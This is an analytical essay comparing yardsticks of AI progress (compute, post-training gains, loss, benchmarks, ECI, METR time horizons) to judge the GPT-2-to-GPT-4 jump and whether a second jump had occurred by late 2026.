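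But one can show a large change without giving the models ages. Vaintrob suggests putting outputs side by side and naming milestones. For example, GPT-2 had trouble counting to five, and GPT-4 passed the bar exam. These facts don't depend on which group of test takers the models are compared with, and they don't imply anything about the models' other abilities.

Milestones don't measure the size of a jump, so nobody can use them to predict another of the same size, but they do make forecasts easier to check. Aschenbrenner's prediction already includes one, an AI system that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027. People can judge whether such a system exists without agreeing on what age of schoolchild GPT-4 resembled.

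## How much of the jump came from changes other than scale?

There is no single figure for how much of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came from changes other than scale, because the share depends on how one measures improvement. People judged that training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did, but the same training made no difference on many standard language tests. The share also depends on which change one counts first, because some changes help large models much more than small ones.

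### What else changed

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | About 10 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit | Undisclosed, but probably trillions of tokens |
| Design | Transformer | Transformer, details undisclosed |
| Human feedback | None | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| How people used it | Gave it text to continue | Gave it instructions, often asking for step-by-step reasoning |
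| Tools | None | Web browsing and running code, added after release |
| Context length (how much text it can take in at once) | 1,024 tokens | 8,000 to 32,000 tokens |

A developer has to train a new base model to benefit from better text or better designs, because both affect pretraining. Developers can make most of the other changes to an existing model, and OpenAI kept making them after it released GPT-4. *Situational Awareness* reports that GPT-4's score on MATH, the set of competition problems, rose from about 50% at release to 72% by June 2024. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, it rose from about 40% to 50%.

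GPT-4 also gained nearly 100 points on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of these comparisons. The gap between Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus was also about 100 points, and Opus cost about 50 times as much.

John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, credited the gains from the original GPT-4 to later versions to post-training. Some may have come from pretraining, since METR suspected that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, had a different base model. Because "GPT-4" refers to several models, the size of the jump depends on which one is used. If GPT-2 scores roughly zero on MATH, the jump in percentage points is 44% larger with the 2024 version than with the original.

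### Pricing a change in compute

It is hard to compare the effects of giving a model a web browser, improving its training text and making it larger. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses many such changes in a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which the original model's training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with 10^22 FLOP does as well after a change as an unchanged model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain is 5.

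The researchers relied on published results instead of running their own experiments. Often they could find only a minimum for the gain from a change. For example, if a small model with the change beats an unchanged model that used 20 times as much compute, the gain is equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in compute.

One of the largest estimated gains from changes other than scale is for training on human feedback, which OpenAI used in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples of good responses written by people. People then compared several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to write answers that the second model rated highly. All of this took about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining.

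Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The InstructGPT model was slightly smaller than GPT-2, and its pretraining took about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, less than the estimate for GPT-2. However, it was trained on GPT-3's text, which was better than GPT-2's. If we judge by raters' preferences, better text and human feedback together improved a model of GPT-2's size more than the whole increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

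Davidson and colleagues estimate that human feedback improved instruction following by more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have. Fine-tuning on written examples helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and reinforcement learning then helped more than a further 130-fold increase. These multiply to 3,900, or 3.6 orders of magnitude, which is about as much as raw compute grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues consider the figure too optimistic, because the reinforcement learning optimized for exactly what the raters were judging.

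Other changes also had very different values on different tests.

| Change | Where it helped most | Where it helped less |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Over 3,900 times (following instructions) | No gain (many language benchmarks) |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 times (hard maths) | About 5 times (science questions) |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 times (SuperGLUE, a set of language tests) | About 2 times (two other benchmarks) |
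| Access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 times (facts and maths) | No gain (translation) |

Most of the changes in the survey had a gain above 5 on some benchmark, and many had a gain above 20. Aschenbrenner summarizes the gains as 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. A single change therefore usually contributed much less than the jump's 3.3 to 4.0 OOMs of raw compute, but GPT-4 combined several changes. Nobody knows their combined gain, but Davidson and colleagues suspect it is well below the product of the separate gains, since each further change to a model probably adds less on the same task.

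### Why the exchange rate differs by task

Some of the variation arises because a change can help with one task and not another, as a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with translation. But if we measure a change by how much extra compute would produce the same improvement, the result also depends on how much compute helps with the task. When extra compute helps only a little, a modest improvement can look enormous.

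In one case from the survey, researchers trained a model to check each step of a maths solution instead of only the final answer. Using it to choose among candidate solutions raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times as much compute had gained 20 points. If each OOM of compute adds the same number of points, the gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

If 200 times as much compute had added only 4 points, the new technique's 8-point improvement would be worth 200^(8/4), or 40,000, times as much compute. The technique would be no better than before, but extra compute would improve the score less.

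This seems to have happened with the scientific papers in the table. Davidson and colleagues assumed a straight-line relationship between score and the logarithm of compute. They estimated that fine-tuning on the papers and taking the model's most common answer was equivalent to using 1,200,000 times the compute on MATH, but only 12 times on a set of science questions. They call some of these figures implausibly high and attribute this to the straight-line assumption.

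Some changes have no equivalent in training compute. A model without internet access can't look up yesterday's news however much compute goes into training it, so no amount of compute is equivalent to giving it a browser. The same is true of many agent programs, which let a model run code and keep notes while it works. These are among the changes that Aschenbrenner expected to matter most after GPT-4.

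How much pretraining compute a technique is worth also depends on the size of the model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helps large models more than small ones, so an estimate made on a small model would be too low for GPT-4. Publication habits bias estimates upward, because researchers who invent a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. Davidson and colleagues put little weight on any one of their estimates, but think that together they show changes requiring little compute can be worth one or two OOMs of pretraining compute.

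### One base model, three scores

METR compared different versions of GPT-4 directly by testing them on the same 195 tasks, which required actions such as setting up a web server or finding a weakness in a computer system. According to *Situational Awareness*, the base model completed 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and the best later combination of post-training, tools and agent software completed nearly 40%.

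Most of that improvement came from OpenAI. The version it released in June 2023, three months after the original, completed 30% with the same simple agent software. METR's own tools and software then raised the score to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

The gain from GPT-4's base model to its June version was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, so on these tasks post-training was worth at least a tenfold increase in compute, plus whatever GPT-4 gained over GPT-3.5 from better methods.

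That may overstate the effect of post-training. METR spent only a day or two looking for good prompts for the base model, and more effort would probably have raised its 5% score. METR also chose tasks that agents of the time could partly do, which tends to exaggerate differences between those agents. Still, this is the clearest evidence about GPT-4 itself, because the score rose several-fold while pretraining stayed the same.

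### Better text or better models?

Pretraining also improved for reasons other than compute. Patel and Han separated two of them, better training recipes and better text, by combining recipes and text collections from different years. Their 2019 starting point suits the jump well because it used GPT-2's recipe, including its design and training settings, and OpenWebText, a public collection that closely resembles the text OpenAI used for GPT-2. For 2025, they used the public recipe for OLMo 2, an open model, and text from across the web, filtered by a program trained to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

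At 10^19 FLOP, newer text brought a 12.0-fold gain and newer recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han describe the gain from text as 3.24 times as large, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. In OOMs, the gains are 1.08 and 0.57, so text accounts for about two-thirds of the total. If both improved steadily over the six years, four of those years would have brought a 5.2-fold gain from text and a 2.4-fold gain from recipes.

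The two gains were mostly independent. Adding an effect for the text and an effect for the recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Newer text helped old recipes about as much as new ones, so the order in which we count these two changes hardly matters.

The main weakness is that the largest runs used about 400 times less compute than GPT-2 and about two million times less than GPT-4. A small model can hold little information, so it gains a lot from carefully selected training text. Patel and Han think a large model might do better with more text of lower quality, partly because strict filtering leaves so little text that training must repeat it dozens of times.

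They also think their method undervalues better recipes. Much research on model design has aimed to make large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them from breaking down or running out of memory. A new recipe that only matches the old one at 10^19 FLOP counts as no improvement in the experiment, even if the old one would have failed at GPT-4's scale.

A small model can also be trained to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate BERT and kept 97% of its performance with about 3% of the compute. Such gains require a better model to imitate, so they help companies that are catching up more than they help the leader.

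### Gains at equal loss

Comparing losses is another way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of what came afterwards. If two models predict text equally well but one is much more capable, the difference probably came from post-training or from how the model uses computing time when answering a question. Kaplan made this comparison for OpenAI's models, using the losses OpenAI published and Anthropic's capability index, and oaoage tabulates the results.

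| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scale appears to be close to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-4 Turbo, released a month before GPT-4o, scores 127.6. If the units are also similar, changes after pretraining added almost as much as the whole step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is about 24 ECI points.

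Anthropic's models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough way to convert OpenAI's gain into pretraining compute. Toby Ord writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that it added another factor of ten in pretraining compute. It scores 10 points above GPT-4o. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would take 2.2 such increases, or about 160 times the compute. But if OpenAI's pretraining was going badly in those years, as gw suspects, a tenfold increase added fewer points than it should have, and the true figure is lower.

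Don't Worry About the Vase concludes from OpenAI's losses that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. That seems right for the most capable models, but it leaves out cost. OpenAI charged between a sixth and a quarter as much for GPT-4o as for earlier models at GPT-4's level, so some progress in pretraining may have gone into making models cheaper instead of better.

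Ivanov predicted ECI scores from loss and release date. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

His 19 models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Estimates based on a single developer's models varied more, but each either fell within the original interval or had an interval that included 52%. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies. Developers of open models may gain more after pretraining because they can train on the answers of stronger models, which the leaders can't do.

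The 52% also excludes the gain from switching to reasoning models, since every model in the sample was already one. OpenAI's 22 points include that gain, which may be why they are so much larger than 6.9 even though o3 came out only about a year after GPT-4o. Ivanov's figure is therefore closer to the steady gain that continues after developers make a big change.

### Why the shares don't add up

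Suppose a base model solves 1% of the problems on a test. More compute alone raises this to 9%, and so does post-training alone. Together they raise it to 50%.

| | Without post-training | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 1% | 9% |
| New compute | 9% | 50% |

The total gain is 49 points. If we add compute first, it accounts for 8 points and post-training accounts for the other 41, or 84% of the gain. If we add post-training first, it accounts for 16%. Both calculations are valid and use the same four scores.

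Averaging the two orders gives each change half the gain. In this example, the order also makes no difference if the gain is measured in log-odds, because each change multiplies the odds of success by about ten whether or not the other is present.

That doesn't always work. Suppose post-training does nothing for the small model, so that the top right score is 1% instead of 9%. Post-training then adds nothing if it comes first and 41 points if it comes second. Switching to log-odds doesn't help, since a change from 1% to 1% is zero on any scale. Davidson and colleagues describe several changes that come close to this. Small models gained little from solved examples in the prompt, and small versions of a model trained to use tools struggled to learn to use them.

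Compute and model design can also interact. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers brought a larger gain in bigger training runs, and that extra gain came from the new design and the extra compute together.

Researchers can test GPT-4 before and after post-training, as METR did, but they can't do the same for GPT-2 because OpenAI never gave it the post-training it gave GPT-4. The small InstructGPT model is a partial substitute. Its results suggest that human feedback would have made GPT-2 much better at following instructions, but they can't show whether GPT-2 would have become any better at passing exams.

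### Which changes can happen again?

OpenAI can keep improving its assistants, but it can only once go from a model that may answer a question with more questions to one trained to help. Asking for step-by-step reasoning is also mostly a one-time gain, because it adds little when a model already reasons at length.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the 2022 switch to a better balance between model size and training text as a one-time correction of a mistake.

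Better text can bring repeated gains, but perhaps not indefinitely. Patel and Han point out that nobody is generating another internet, and that people can filter a fixed collection only so many times. Text written by models might solve this, and they see no particular reason it won't, but their experiment didn't test it. They also mention researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI systems could speed up the work of improving text, because a computer can easily test which text produces a better model.

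Developers can also extend reinforcement learning to new kinds of task and let models think for longer. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated the possible benefit of longer thinking from a study of the board game Hex, in which 1.2 OOMs more compute during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. At that rate, thinking for 10,000 times as long would be worth about 3 OOMs of training compute, roughly a generational jump. But a developer pays for training once and for longer thinking every time someone asks a question.

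Progress since GPT-4 suggests that new kinds of change can take over from old ones. METR's tools added only 8 points to a well-trained GPT-4, so METR tentatively concluded that such a model is hard to improve much further without more pretraining. OpenAI's reasoning models then made a large gain at equal loss, using a method METR hadn't tried. Ivanov's figure of 6.9 points a year shows that open models also kept improving after the first reasoning models came out. Efficiency estimates that include post-training are correspondingly high. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year.

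A developer can therefore repeat the whole set of changes only by replacing each one-time change with something new that improves results as much on the chosen measure. If nothing replaced the switch from base model to assistant, a second jump would need an extra 2.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute on the benchmarks where InstructGPT's training helped as much as a 130-fold increase in compute. That is about two years of growth at the trend Aschenbrenner cites. The jump would need no extra compute on the many benchmarks where that training made no difference.

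## Has a second jump of the same size happened since GPT-4?

By November 2026, 44 months had passed since OpenAI released GPT-4, almost as long as the 49 months between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The yardsticks differ widely on how much of a second jump developers had covered by then, whereas they would roughly agree if the jump were a well-defined unit. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models have covered at most a third of a second jump by training compute, but Anthropic completed one in early 2026 by METR's time horizon.

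### Version numbers

The easiest way to look for a second jump is to count up two more version numbers, from GPT-4 to GPT-6. By that count the second jump has happened, since OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026.

GPT version numbers used to track pretraining compute fairly closely. By one rule of thumb, half a version meant about ten times as much compute, so a whole version meant about 100 times as much. The actual increases were close to that, at about 75 times from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 70 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, also fits the rule, since Toby Ord says it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

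If each new GPT number meant 100 times as much training compute, GPT-5 should have taken about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI found that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Many forecasters had been using "GPT-5" to mean a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Sam Altman had said months before the release that GPT-5 would be a system combining much of OpenAI's technology, including its reasoning model o3.

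Obsolete argues that if OpenAI had announced o3 as "GPT-5" in December 2024, the name would probably have seemed more deserved. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would then have taken 21 months instead of 29.

Release dates were no better a guide. The gaps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were 248, 469 and 1,020 days, roughly doubling each time. GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4, in August 2025, whereas extending the pattern would have put it in late 2028.

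### The yardsticks side by side

The table compares the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with progress since GPT-4. The last column shows what percentage of a second jump of that size developers had completed by late 2026.

| Yardstick | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-4 to late 2026 | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 110% |
| Training compute (most Claude models) | 3.3–4.0 OOMs | Under about 1 OOM | At most 0.4–1.1 OOMs | At most 10–33% |
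| Compute and better methods (most Claude models) | 5.6–7.7 OOMs | Under about 2.1–3.4 OOMs | At most 2.4–4.3 OOMs | At most 43–56% |
| Loss on OpenAI's code | Unpublished | Probably very little | 0.15 | Roughly 8–67% |
| MMLU | 54 points | A few points | At most 7 points | At most 13% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 34–75 points, a rough guess | 24 points | 51–54 points | 70–160% |
| Time horizon | 130-fold | 25-fold | At least 133-fold | At least 100% |
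| Comparison with people | Preschooler to smart high-school student | To "PhD-level expert", in Altman's words | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Complete in mathematics, arguably |

### Compute

The compute row relies on Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. That limit is 2.5 times GPT-4's compute if GPT-4 used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and 12.5 times if it used 8 × 10^24.

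The statement covers "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. He considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5. That would be about 14 times the central estimate for GPT-4, or 1.2 OOMs, which is only about a third of the original jump. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its 10^26 limit includes post-training.

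Other companies have used more compute. A one-year audit of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, based on public data up to June 2025, placed xAI's Grok 3 about 0.4 OOMs above his trend line. That works out to about 1.4 OOMs above GPT-4, again far short of 3.3.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about 70 times GPT-4's compute, as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If he is right, about half of a second jump in raw compute will have taken four years.

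Counting better methods raises the share of a second jump that has been completed. If methods multiply effective compute by 3 every year, both before and after GPT-4, the original jump was 5.6 orders of magnitude, and a late-2026 model trained with 10^26 FLOP is 2.4 above GPT-4, or 43% of a jump. If methods multiply it by 10 every year, the figures are 7.7 and 4.3, or 56%, so the share is about half at either rate. But if methods improved threefold a year before GPT-4 and tenfold a year since, the share rises to 77%.

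### Loss

The loss of OpenAI's main models was about 0.91 for GPT-4, hardly changed through GPT-5.2, and then fell steeply in 2026. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

Only OpenAI knows GPT-2's loss on the same code, so outsiders have to estimate the share indirectly. With the Chinchilla exponent, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to 0.5 OOMs of effective compute if the floor is zero, and more if the floor is higher. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI is right that it can reach 0.68, the floor must be below that. A floor just under 0.68 would make the fall equivalent to about 3 OOMs.

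Aschenbrenner estimates the original jump at 4.5–6 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If the Chinchilla exponent applies to code, the later fall is therefore worth between 8% and 67% of that jump, so the second jump is incomplete even at the top of the range.

Anthropic's loss fell on a different schedule from OpenAI's. It went from 0.313 for Claude 1, released in the same month as GPT-4, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model in November 2026. Almost half of that fall had happened by June 2024, when OpenAI's loss had barely changed. So even researchers who agree to use loss would give different dates for the halfway point, depending on which company they looked at.

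### Tests

MMLU can't show a second jump because GPT-4's score of 86.4% left too little room for another 54-point gain. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Scores rose to 88.7% with GPT-4o and 90.2% with GPT-4.1, and companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by using different benchmarks for the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. For each step, it looked for benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and that the earlier model struggled with. It then compared the gains in percentage points and found very large improvements in both periods.

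This is good evidence that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4, but the method would tend to show large gains even if progress had slowed. If researchers choose tests on which the old model scores under 30%, and the new model scores over 80% on most of them, the typical gain will be more than 50 points, whether the tests cover a wide or narrow range of difficulty. If GPT-5 had been a smaller advance, people would probably have cited somewhat easier tests, on which it could still have gained 50 points.

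Epoch AI acknowledges that its choice of tests was subjective and that percentage points are an imperfect measure. Because it lacked some scores for the original GPT-4, it used a version from June 2023 for graduate-level science questions and the hardest MATH problems, and one from April 2024 for a mathematics competition. These later versions were probably better than the original, so the comparison may understate the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on those tests.

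GPT-4 scores 126 on the extended ECI. On Anthropic's own version of the index, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176 and Fable 5.2 scores 179. If the two scales match, the gain since GPT-4 is 51 to 54 points, more than twice the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Whether that amounts to a second jump depends on GPT-2's position on the scale. If GPT-2 was 75 points below GPT-4, the gain is about 70% of the first jump, and if it was 34 points below, about 160%.

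The two scales may not match at high scores. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A rise from 154 to 179 in one year would be 25 points, almost twice the recent trend of 14 points a year. Progress may have sped up again, or Anthropic's version of the scale may space high scores further apart. Anthropic also tested its own models with their best internal settings but OpenAI's with public ones, which could inflate Fable's score but not GPT-6.2's.

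### Time horizons

METR's time horizon grew about 130-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon 133 times as long as GPT-4's. On a logarithmic scale, that is a second jump of about the same size, and it took 35 months, compared with 49 for the first. GPT-5's horizon was about two-thirds of the way there on the same scale.

The result depends partly on how accurately METR estimated the time people need for each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include uncertainty about those times. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

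An error that changed every horizon by the same factor would cancel out, because the jump is a ratio, but an error that affected only long tasks would not. For instance, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test for. If GPT-4's horizon were right and Opus 4.6's were off by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the later gain would be between 58-fold and 306-fold. On the logarithmic scale, that is 83% to 117% of the original jump.

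The size of the original jump is uncertain because GPT-2's time horizon might have been as long as 0.13 minutes. In that case, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would be only about 42-fold, and the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would equal 1.3 jumps of that size.

Measuring AI progress has become harder since GPT-4. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. One reason is that researchers need people to complete the tasks, and timing people on a task that takes weeks is expensive.

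### Comparison with people

Aschenbrenner expected a second jump to produce models that outperform people with doctorates and can do an AI researcher's job, probably by the end of 2027. In mathematics, AI has arguably gone further already. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, describes how prime numbers are distributed. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

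Very few people with doctorates could have contributed to such a proof, so "PhD level" understates the result. But Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, and mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. The proof doesn't show that Claude could take over an AI researcher's whole job, which also involves choosing what to study and running experiments whose results are hard to interpret. By Aschenbrenner's milestone, the second jump may therefore be unfinished, even though in one field AI has surpassed the PhDs he compared it to.

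### Why the yardsticks disagree

OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-4 largely by multiplying training compute. Since then, companies have relied more on better methods and reinforcement learning, and raw compute doesn't measure the gains from either.

The gap between compute and ability could keep widening. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay among the leaders without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. Measured by compute, its models would then stay less than a third of the way to a second jump, however capable they became. This matters for laws as well as forecasts, since California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models. Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10^25.

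Loss reflects better pretraining methods but not reinforcement learning, which is why OpenAI's models could improve on tests before 2026 while their loss hardly changed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but no upper limit.

It is harder to explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in 2026 while the capability indexes kept to their trend. In a December 2026 research note, METR tentatively suggests that this happened because models also differ in how well they use extra output. Techkoll adds that both the ECI and METR's index let models use output flexibly, so a model's score depends on this ability as well as on how well it predicts.

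The made-up figures below show how this could work.

| | Gain from better prediction | Gain from better use of output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 3 points a year | 11 points a year | 14 points a year |
| During 2026 | 9 points a year | 5 points a year | 14 points a year |

The gain from prediction triples, so the loss curve bends sharply, but the index keeps rising at the same rate. For this to happen, the other source of progress must slow down at the same time. A company could cause both changes by moving researchers and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, so the timing need not be a coincidence.

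Progress on the indexes has also sped up, at different times for different companies. According to a late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up could be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier, though many people attribute it to AI agents helping with research.

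The cause of the speed-up affects how soon a third jump might come. If each company gets one lasting speed-up from reasoning models, progress should continue at roughly the new rate. If Anthropic's speed-up came from AI helping with research, better models could bring further speed-ups. ECI scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because both would have produced the same change in slope so far.

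### Was GPT-5 a disappointment?

GPT-5 set off a public argument about whether progress had stalled. New Scientist reported that its modest gains suggested a slowdown, The New Yorker asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete replied that these articles compared GPT-5 with the wrong models.

People compared GPT-4 with much older technology, because ChatGPT's first users had GPT-3.5. By 2025 several companies were releasing strong models every few months, and people compared GPT-5 with the best of those. On the ECI and Anthropic's version of it, GPT-5 was about 1 point ahead of o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, and 24 points ahead of GPT-4. Someone could reasonably call GPT-5 a small step or a large one, depending on which model they had used before.

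Obsolete collected evidence that the change since GPT-4 was large. GPT-4 Turbo, a version from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, while GPT-5 solved 65%. A million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. That gain was smaller than the 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but much larger than the 9-fold gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the step that had astonished ChatGPT's users.

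Obsolete also gave a reason why a later jump of equal size might impress people less. GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and the models that learned to do so opened up many new uses at once. As models improve, fewer such thresholds remain for ordinary users, and non-experts have trouble seeing the gains in difficult mathematics and programming. This is plausible for the typical ChatGPT user, but a mathematician or programmer would notice those gains.

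GPT-4 is the right comparison for judging whether a second jump has happened. A model's lead over last month's best competitor depends on how often companies release models, and a company could make every release disappointing by releasing ten times as many.

The choice of comparison may have affected policy. Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete notes that Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China soon afterwards, although the timing doesn't show that GPT-5's reception influenced the decision.

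### Auditing Aschenbrenner's forecast

Two months before that argument, the one-year audit of Aschenbrenner's forecasts had concluded that they were broadly on track. It mostly measured inputs, such as compute, methods, spending, chips and electricity, and explicitly left open whether growth in infrastructure would make models correspondingly more able. The audit and the newspapers could therefore both be right, since the newspapers were judging what GPT-5 could do.

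The evidence was mixed even on inputs. Grok 3's raw compute was above Aschenbrenner's forecast, but that of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models was a third to half an order of magnitude below it. The largest training clusters were also behind schedule, and AI revenue was several months behind. Investment and chip production roughly matched his forecasts.

The audit's figures for methods and unhobbling are less reliable. It estimated that better methods had made training 3.5 to 10 times as efficient since GPT-4, and spread that gain over 15 months to get 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year. But GPT-4 was 27 months old in June 2025. Using 27 months gives about 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year, which is below Aschenbrenner's 0.5.

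The audit seems to treat a doubled test score from unhobbling as equivalent to doubled compute. In one of its examples, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, a 4.5-fold gain. If the model had started at 1%, the same final score would have counted as a 71-fold gain, although the finished model would be no better. The compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues use avoids this problem. The audit describes its conversion as heuristic and unrigorous.

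Later evidence makes Aschenbrenner's forecast look less accurate on raw compute and more accurate on ability. His rate of half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4 would have brought training runs to about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than a tenth of that. Models reached expert-level mathematics before training compute reached the level he projected.
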